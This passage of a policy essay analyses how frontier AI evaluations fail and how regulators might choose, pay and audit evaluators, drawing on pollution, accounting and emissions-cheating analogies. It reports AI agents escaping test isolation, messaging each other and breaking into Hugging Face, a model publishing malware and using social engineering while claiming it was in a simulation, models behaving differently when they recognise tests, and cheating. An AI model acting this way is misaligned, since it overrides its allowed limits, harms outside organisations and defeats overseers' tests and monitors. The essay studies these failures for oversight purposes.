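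Astra's reasoning often included statements that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, these figures greatly overstate the danger to real software. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

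Testers could make tests more convincing by using real systems, but any failure would do real harm. UK AISI sometimes gives models open internet access and switches off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that, during one routine test, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### What a pass is worth

Nobody knows how many dangerous models current tests miss, but a hypothetical example can show why this matters. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 50 of them (5%) dangerous, and the test catches 70% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. It would catch 35 dangerous models and clear the other 15 (false clearances). It would also clear 855 safe models and fail the other 95 (false alarms).

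| Test | Dangerous share of cleared models | Dangerous share of failed models |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of dangerous models | 15 of 870 (1.7%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |
| Catches 40% of dangerous models | 30 of 885 (3.4%) | 20 of 115 (17%) |

Even with the better test, almost three-quarters of the models that fail are safe, because far more of the tested models are safe than dangerous. A developer that says its model is safe despite failing will therefore often be right. A failure still matters because it raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to 27%.

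With the weaker test, a cleared model is twice as likely to be dangerous, although the developer receives the same pass. Evaluation awareness could weaken a test by about this much. Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 41.1% of the time, as Astra did in Apollo's samples, and always behaves well when it does. A test that would otherwise catch 70% of such models would then catch about 41%. This estimate is rough. The real loss could be much smaller, because testers repeat their tests and a single run in which the model behaves badly can expose it. The loss could also be larger if models recognise tests without mentioning it.

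A second test helps if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with two independent tests that each catch 40% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones. If she rejects any model that fails either test, rather than using one test alone, the share of dangerous models among those she clears falls from 3.4% to 2.3%, but she rejects about 181 safe models instead of 95. If the dangerous models can recognise both tests and behave safely during them, the second test catches no more of them and still rejects additional safe models.

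Testers can estimate part of the catch rate by planting a fault and seeing whether their colleagues find it. OpenAI did something like this when it told Astra to underperform. The method measures only how well testers catch the kinds of danger somebody thought to plant. It also can't be used to estimate the share of models that are dangerous to begin with, which is the other invented figure (5%).

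### When to block a release

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its test result. A simple rule is to block the release if

p × harm > (1 − p) × cost of delay

The left side is the expected damage from releasing the model, and the right side is the expected loss from holding back a model that turns out to be safe. Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage on average, and delaying a safe one would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits.

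If Heron passes the stronger test, p is 1.7%. The expected damage is then $1.7 billion, slightly less than the $1.97 billion expected cost of delay, so the regulator should allow the release. If Heron passes the weaker test, p is 3.4% and the expected damage is $3.4 billion, so she should block it. If it fails either test, she should certainly block it.

The decision changes when p reaches about 2%. If the harm were $1 trillion, that threshold would fall to 0.2%, and a test that clears 90% of safe models would have to catch about 97% of dangerous ones before a pass could justify release. If the harm were only $20 billion, the threshold would be about 9%, and the regulator could release even an untested model, with its 5% chance of being dangerous. How good a test must be therefore depends heavily on the harm she fears, and a test that is good enough for ordinary cybercrime may fall far short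 for a pandemic.

The rule is too simple in several ways. Like the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk, it counts a catastrophe only by its expected harm. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival may release a similar model anyway. Both sides can also manipulate the figures, since the developer has reason to exaggerate the losses from delay, and an official who expects blame for a disaster has reason to exaggerate the harm. Writing the figures down at least makes them state their assumptions.

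### Deciding with weak tests

A regulator can allow for error with a safety margin, by setting the limit well below the level at which she thinks the danger begins. METR could only place the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, between 75 and 350 minutes, but it still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. If the danger began at 40 hours, the model's true time horizon could be six times the top of that range, or 35 hours, without changing the decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range reaches 40 hours under METR's usual scoring, which would leave no margin if the danger began there.

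Relying on a safety margin is justified when a model's results are so far below the limit that likely errors wouldn't change the decision. Margins become less reliable as models improve. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but both Astra models did. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can show that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability does. A larger margin also causes more false alarms. Suppose a stricter limit lets the test catch 90% of dangerous models but clear only 70% of safe ones. Fewer than 1% of cleared models would then be dangerous, but false alarms would triple to 285 out of 950 safe models.

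Another response is to make the developer prove that the model is safe, usually through a safety case. Heron's developer might claim that releasing the model won't materially help a novice make a pathogen. It could argue that Heron lacks the ability to help, or that Heron has the ability but the filters will stop anyone from using it. Either way, it would list its evidence and the assumptions connecting that evidence to the claim. If an assumption later failed, the case would lapse, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings.

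Small doubts about several assumptions can add up to serious doubt about a conclusion. Suppose the argument that Heron lacks the ability depends on four assumptions: the testers considered the right threats, their tasks resembled real use, they drew out the model's full ability, and the model didn't behave differently because of the test. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. To be 95% confident in the argument, a reviewer would need to be almost 99% confident in each assumption.

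Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to publish these assumptions where it is safe to do so, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse, partly because testers can work with fewer restrictions than the public. They don't see how anyone could currently justify such assumptions for a model that acts on its own.

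Critics can fairly object that a strict version of this rule would amount to a moratorium, since no developer could meet it. Supporters might accept a moratorium for the worst dangers. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, the simple rule also blocks a model that has passed either of the tests above. A full burden of proof is best justified when the possible harm is extreme and the testers say that a pass means little, as Apollo did about Astra's behaviour. It is hard to justify for a model with clearly modest abilities.

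In a conditional release, the developer accepts that a model is dangerous and relies on limits to its use. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking and needed safeguards against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It then released the model with filters and monitoring, and reserved some abilities for vetted users. In one set of tasks, which required showing that a security flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders.

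Results like these can justify a conditional release, because they show that the danger depends on something the developer controls. The fall from 12% to 0.4% in UK AISI's simulation also suggests that clear instructions remove most, but not all, of the problem. But tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of ability. Four outside companies found no way past Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI, which had more access, did find new ways to get prohibited help, and then addressed them. It also concedes that its monitoring may miss harmful actions or stop them too late. Regulators who rely on conditions therefore need the power to tighten them after release. They can't enforce conditions once a developer has published the model's weights.

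The remaining option is to give nobody outside the developer a veto, as the American disclosure laws and OpenAI's blueprint do. Its supporters can argue that officials shouldn't block products based on inaccurate tests. In the extreme case, a test fails 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A model that fails is then no more likely to be dangerous than one that passes, so a veto based on the test would block models at random.

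But a useless test doesn't justify releasing a model either. If 5% of models are dangerous and each dangerous model would do $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $5 billion per model, and the simple rule would block every model until someone found a better test. The case against a veto therefore also needs evidence that dangerous models are rare or that the harm would be limited. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the rule would allow release without any test. The best evidence would be a capability test without safeguards, in which skilled testers tried hard and the model still added little to what people can already do. METR's findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come fairly close to this standard for the risks METR examined, but the results for Astra's hacking ability do not.

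## How findings should change the tests

A test can improve if someone compares its results with what models later do and finds out why the two differ. Developers learned a great deal this way in 2026, but often too late. OpenAI staff noticed in May that AI agents were getting around the limits of their test environment, and in July the company's agents broke into another firm's computers. The law could help by requiring that such warnings reach people who can act on them.

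### A feedback procedure

A regulator could require five steps and make someone responsible for each.

| Step | Who acts | What the law must make them share |
|---|---|---|
| Record a prediction before release | The developer and an outside evaluator, separately | The prediction, the version of the test behind it, and what would prove it wrong |
| Compare it with what happens in use | The developer, while the regulator checks a sample | Incidents, near misses, how much use the developer monitored, and how often its monitor catches planted cases |
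| Find out why the test was wrong | An independent investigator | The developer gives the investigator full records and access to the model and staff; the investigator publishes the findings |
| Change the test | The body that sets the standard | The cause, with all developers; the corrected test, with all evaluators |
| Re-examine models that passed the old test | Evaluators, on the regulator's orders | Every cleared model still in use, including inside the company, and its new result |

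Suppose Heron's developer predicts that the model will exceed its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, while an outside evaluator predicts fewer than 1 in 2,000. Both send their predictions to the regulator before release, so neither can change them later. In the first month customers run 2 million sessions, and the developer's monitor finds 300 cases, or about 1 in 6,700. That is more than the developer predicted but consistent with the evaluator's prediction. If the monitor catches only a quarter of planted cases, though, the true number is probably nearer 1,200, or 1 in 1,700, and both predictions were too optimistic.

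Predictions can also begin before training. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging a model partly by whether it can do more or less than its developer expected. A surprise in either direction shows that the developer understands the model less well than it thought, even if the model passes every test. UK AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest practice network, and the error was useful for the same reason.

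The comparison works poorly for rare disasters. If Heron's customers run 2 million sessions without a catastrophe, and the monitor would have caught one, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 670,000 sessions. Predictions should therefore include near misses, which happen often enough to measure.

When a test exaggerates a danger, the error is also harder to discover than when it misses one. If a developer holds Heron back after a false alarm, nobody sees how it would have behaved in use. If the developer releases it with strong filters and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the filters worked or were unnecessary. A regulator that learns only from disasters will keep making the tests stricter, so it should also order occasional controlled trials of models that failed them.

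When the test changes, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a worse score comes from a more dangerous model or a harder test.

Retesting models that have already been cleared will produce many false alarms. The better of the hypothetical tests described earlier cleared 870 models, 15 of them dangerous. If a new test detects nine of those 15 and wrongly fails a tenth of the 855 safe ones, the regulator must investigate about 95 models to find nine dangerous ones. A failed retest should therefore lead to a closer review, with temporary limits on the riskiest uses, rather than automatic withdrawal. The regulator also should not fine a developer that passed the old test honestly.

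The European Code of Practice and the FRONTIER bill both contain parts of this procedure, but no American law yet links incidents to changes in the test, or links those changes to the models that passed the old version.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than the versions it offers customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

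In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of what the team had seen. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

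OpenAI investigated the whole episode and published a technical report in August. It also invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company didn't pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

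The outside report found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers, but they already knew how to produce those. They believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the attack couldn't have improved their results. A developer that accepted the early accounts might have hidden the answers more carefully and left the agents with just as much reason to attack.

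The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. It monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during all training and evaluation in which they use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

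OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a company should expect good results when it tests its monitoring on an incident it has just spent weeks studying. A better test would use incidents the designers haven't seen.

OpenAI also built a new evaluation from the incident and found that a model's tendency to attack the company's infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A regulator needs results both with and without these protections, because testing only the unprotected model may exaggerate the danger to ChatGPT users, while testing only ChatGPT would understate the danger inside OpenAI.

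The outside investigation concentrated on one week in July and didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions it gave the agents, so readers can't judge whether clearer instructions would have helped. METR says that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

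### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

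All of this happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The tests had therefore recorded the dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records. A score shows whether a model solved an exercise, but not whether it broke into someone else's computer in the process. Evaluators should have to review how models reached their results, at least with automated tools.

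Preparing for an outside investigation improved Anthropic's own search. In August, before METR's investigation had properly begun, the company was collecting records for METR to examine and found some that its first search had missed. Those records led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the evidence made a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the proof that it was not in one was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It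 said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

A better network check would address the configuration error, but the model's recklessness was also a cause, and it calls for changes to training and new tests of behaviour. The incidents at both companies show why a regulator should accept a quick first explanation but keep the case open.

Anthropic has now added a hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no solution within the rules, a combination it had never tested before. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Yet the original search had found only six harmful runs among 141,000. Behaviour that is extremely rare across all tests can be common in one situation,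 so testers may learn more from a new situation than from thousands of extra runs of the old ones.

The newer models did better, but it is hard to say how much this means. They took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. No outside authority has decided whether 30% is acceptable.

Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it was withholding the records outsiders needed to check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's September report included the full record of the Mythos 5 run. METR also agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are better than those the investigators had at OpenAI, but in late November METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents.

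### Learning from incidents at other companies

The problem extends beyond two developers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to internal models for a report published in May. It documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It says investigators should be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations first to establish the basic facts.

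Those 44 incidents could help regulators avoid tests that catch only repeats of past incidents. A regulator might show 30 of them to the people designing a new test and keep 14 back. If the finished test would have caught 27 of the 30 but only five of the 14, the designers have mostly learned to recognise the cases they were shown. Fourteen is a small number, so the regulator would need to keep adding new incidents.

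Updating the tests depends on developers reporting what they find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that companies may not tell the authorities or the public even about incidents they identify (CNAS, 2026). It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Confidential reporting would help, but the body that receives the reports must also be able to change the tests.

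### Safety rules for evaluators

Mythos 5 also took the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's own test, which the institute disclosed on 4 August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds that the model used social engineering, meaning it manipulated people. UK AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking that the test was sealed off wouldn't have prevented the incident.

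Anthropic said in September that it also planned to study the records of this test. In the meantime, it had paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and written safety practices for the organisations that run such evaluations (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

By default, evaluators should cut the test environment off from the internet and confirm that it is offline before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that each exercise has a solution. The instructions should tell the model what it may and may not do. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. A monitor should end the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond those limits.

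Some of these practices make tests less informative. If an evaluator gives Heron clear limits, she won't learn what it does when a customer's instructions are vague. She can still study this in a simulation, although Heron may recognise it as one. Live internet access should require a specific reason and a person able to stop the run at once.

Evaluators also hold secrets that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with early access to several developers' models could be an easier target than any of the developers.

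A developer can set such rules as a condition of access. That is better than having no rules, but it lets the company decide whether its examiner has behaved badly enough to lose access. The Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is unclear whether the earlier incident played a part in that decision. Public rules, enforced by someone other than the developer, would make such decisions easier to judge. Government testers should follow them too, and report their own incidents to a separate body.

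The rules should depend on what the evaluator is testing. Anthropic's practices cover organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. A university group that tests a public chatbot's answers about medicine doesn't need the same precautions, and might stop its research if it had to pay for them.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Two well-known benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models, contain many mistakes. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI chose the problems that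 looked most suspicious.

A model that solved all 500 problems could therefore have scored as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. These errors shift scores in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. In a test for dangerous abilities, a check that rejects correct answers would make a model look safer than it is.

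FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These errors occurred even though specialists wrote the problems and the problems have definite answers. Tests of whether a model would help with a weapon or deceive its developer are harder to mark, so regulators should expect errors in them too.

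An auditor can estimate how many errors remain in a test by having two reviewers check it separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests 30 in total. Together they have found 25, leaving about five. The true number will be higher if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

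### Secret and published tests

If evaluators publish their questions, other experts can find mistakes and repeat the test. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. But published questions spread across the internet, so developers can train models on them, even by accident. Publishing questions about weapons may also be dangerous.

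SWE-bench Verified was public, and its tasks ended up in training data. Epoch kept most of FrontierMath private, so fewer people could find its errors. Publishing a benchmark does not guarantee its accuracy, however, since the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified went uncorrected for a long time.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product built to pass a test. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory while each car ran through a fixed, public sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found a large gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception, which involved about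 11 million cars worldwide, in September 2015.

The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, but it did not reveal the details. Europe also introduced road tests. Carmakers still knew the emission limits but could no longer predict exactly how officials would measure their cars' emissions.

People at Volkswagen deliberately wrote software to cheat, whereas a frontier AI model may behave better in tests without anyone intending it, if it recognises that it is being tested. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a secret exercise can still look artificial. The equivalent of driving the car on the road is to compare Heron's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in a random sample of real sessions, with customers' details removed.

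A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard and the method but keep the current questions secret. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An evaluator with 600 questions could use 200 each year, then publish those that aren't dangerous. If outsiders find that 30 of the 200 were faulty, the evaluator can correct the old scores and review the remaining 400. While questions remain secret, a second evaluator with no stake in the test should be able to inspect all of them in confidence. The drawback is the cost of writing new questions, which rises as models become harder to challenge.

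### Changing the standard without a new law

If lawmakers write a particular test into a statute, they must amend the statute whenever the test proves inadequate. They can avoid this by writing the test's purpose into the statute instead, such as preventing models from giving serious help with biological weapons, and letting someone else choose the test.

| Who updates the standard | Advantage | Weakness |
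|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its safety framework | Can act within days | Can also weaken the standard when a rival is ahead |
| A regulator, by issuing rules | The rules bind every developer | Consultation and lawsuits can take years |
| Officials and experts, through a code of practice | Developers and critics can contribute detailed knowledge | Developers may refuse to sign |
| An independent audit standards board | Has permanent staff and can act on each new incident | Needs a law or regulator to make its standards binding |

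Manheim and colleagues argue for a permanent audit standards board that would keep revising the standards and examine how companies develop models as well as the finished products. They think writing fixed standards for AI audits is "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. In about a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to work with images. Other people then built programs that let similar models carry out long tasks, which the original testers hadn't anticipated.

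Their examples show that tests go out of date, but not that an early standard does more harm than having none. Without a standard, the first auditors in Illinois would have to invent their own. The board could instead begin with a provisional standard that has an expiry date. After an incident like those of July, it could issue a temporary test within two weeks and give itself six months to confirm, improve or drop it.

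Company accounting offers two models. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules for American companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors, needs the SEC's approval for its standards. Brundage and colleagues prefer the second model. Requiring approval makes a board more accountable, but it also gives the government a way to delay an inconvenient test.

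A board without that approval requirement can still give way to pressure. In the early 1990s the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed making companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies objected, and in 1994 the Senate urged the board to drop the plan. The board settled for requiring disclosure, and made the expense compulsory only in 2004, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. An AI board would face similar pressure if a new test threatened to delay a flagship model. It would be harder to sway if the law required it to publish its reasons for adopting, changing or dropping a test, along with the incidents it had considered.

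## Who should choose, pay and license the evaluators

Even an up-to-date test is useful only if the evaluator reports the result honestly. Under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own auditor. If the auditor writes a harsh report on Heron, the developer can replace her next year, and its rivals may avoid hiring her too.

### Money and access

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote one of the state's new laws on auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. At a California Senate hearing in October, a METR employee said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters.

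An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on the developer's goodwill if it needs to see unreleased models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this, and the post still reported that the model cheated frequently. But an evaluator who knows that the company will read her draft may soften her wording without being asked.

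Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI companies choosing their own evaluators to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

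### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested pooled payment together with three other changes at factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. The regulator could withdraw the certificate for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

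Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system, which ran for two years from 2009.

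| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the repeat checks |

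Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

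The new system cut that figure by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured the pollution themselves. Factories in the new system polluted less, on average by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity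 to about a tenth of the factories.

The evidence on honesty is stronger than the evidence on pollution, because a few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The reward for accuracy probably helped, because auditors in the new system began reporting noticeably higher pollution at the start of the second year, just when the reward began. But the changes seem to depend on one another. If no one checks the work, an auditor can collect a flat fee without visiting the factory. Even with checks, auditors will also want a reputation for leniency if factories still choose them.

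### What carries over to frontier AI

The experiment suggests that rules on conflicts of interest may not be enough. Illinois sensibly forbids financial ties between the developer and its auditor, and fees that depend on the result. Gujarat had safeguards too, including a three-year limit on working for the same factory, and its auditors still invented readings. Compulsory rotation doesn't remove the reward for leniency if the next client can look for a lenient auditor.

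Repeat checks are harder to use for AI. While two people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results, two honest evaluators may disagree about Heron because one is better at prompting it. If a regulator paid evaluators to agree with a second tester, they might all settle on the same standard prompts and miss the same dangers. The regulator would do better to repeat the factual parts of an audit, such as how many employees can copy Heron's weights, and to plant faults for evaluators to find.

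The regulator would also have to repeat a larger share of the work. If it randomly repeats 20% of visits, an auditor who makes ten visits has about an 89% chance of being checked at least once, compared with only 49% for an auditor who examines three developers a year. With so few frontier developers, a public body could afford to repeat part of every audit.

Random assignment is also difficult with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Frontier evaluators are scarcer and more specialised, so a simple lottery might assign an expert on deception to test a model's biological weapons capabilities. The regulator could instead draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each task, and let the developer object if, say, the chosen evaluator also advises a rival. If only one evaluator is qualified, the developer will know in advance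 who it will be, and the regulator will have to rely more on repeat checks.

Pooled payment is easier to arrange. The researchers in Gujarat had to raise the money themselves, but a permanent fund could charge developers according to their revenue, much as New York will to fund its new oversight office. If five developers each had a $1 million audit every year, the fund would need $5 million a year plus the cost of checks. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward or punish a particular auditor.

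### When honesty pays

An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

chance of being checked × loss of licence > gain from pleasing the client

If the auditor can keep $2 million of business by overlooking a fault at Heron's developer, but would lose $10 million if she lost her licence, the chance of being checked must exceed 20% to deter her.

This assumes that every check of a false report exposes it and that the regulator then always withdraws the licence. If checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the regulator must check more than 40% of audits. If it also withdraws the licence in only half of the proven cases, it must check more than 80%.

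An auditor with more clients has more to lose by being dishonest. If each client is worth $2 million to her and she has five, she risks $10 million of business to keep $2 million. If Heron's developer is her only client, she loses the same $2 million whether she displeases the developer or is caught being dishonest, so even a check on every audit wouldn't give her a reason to be honest. Fines could increase her potential loss, and a common fund could reduce the gain from pleasing the client. Capping the share of her income that comes from one developer would also help, but with five large developers the cap couldn't be much lower than 20%.

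Many evaluators care about more than money, and some joined the field because they fear what AI could do. A licensing system should still work for evaluators who care only about money. It should also account for non-financial rewards, such as early access to the next model.

### Financial auditors after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors rather than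 management.

Companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

Some of the best evidence on the PCAOB's effect comes from auditors outside the United States. Many foreign companies sell shares in the US, but some governments long refused to let the board inspect those companies' auditors. In 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that the prospect of inspection improves audits even when the client pays the auditor.

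Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may also still reach the right conclusion.

Inspections also lose much of their value if auditors know what inspectors will examine. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Its staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million. A similar leak could easily happen in AI, where a small group of specialists moves between developers, evaluators and government.

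The collapse of Arthur Andersen left four firms to audit most large American companies, and a regulator would hesitate to close another. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if only two or three audit firms were qualified. It could still ban individual auditors, impose fines or order someone else to repeat an audit at the original firm's expense.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

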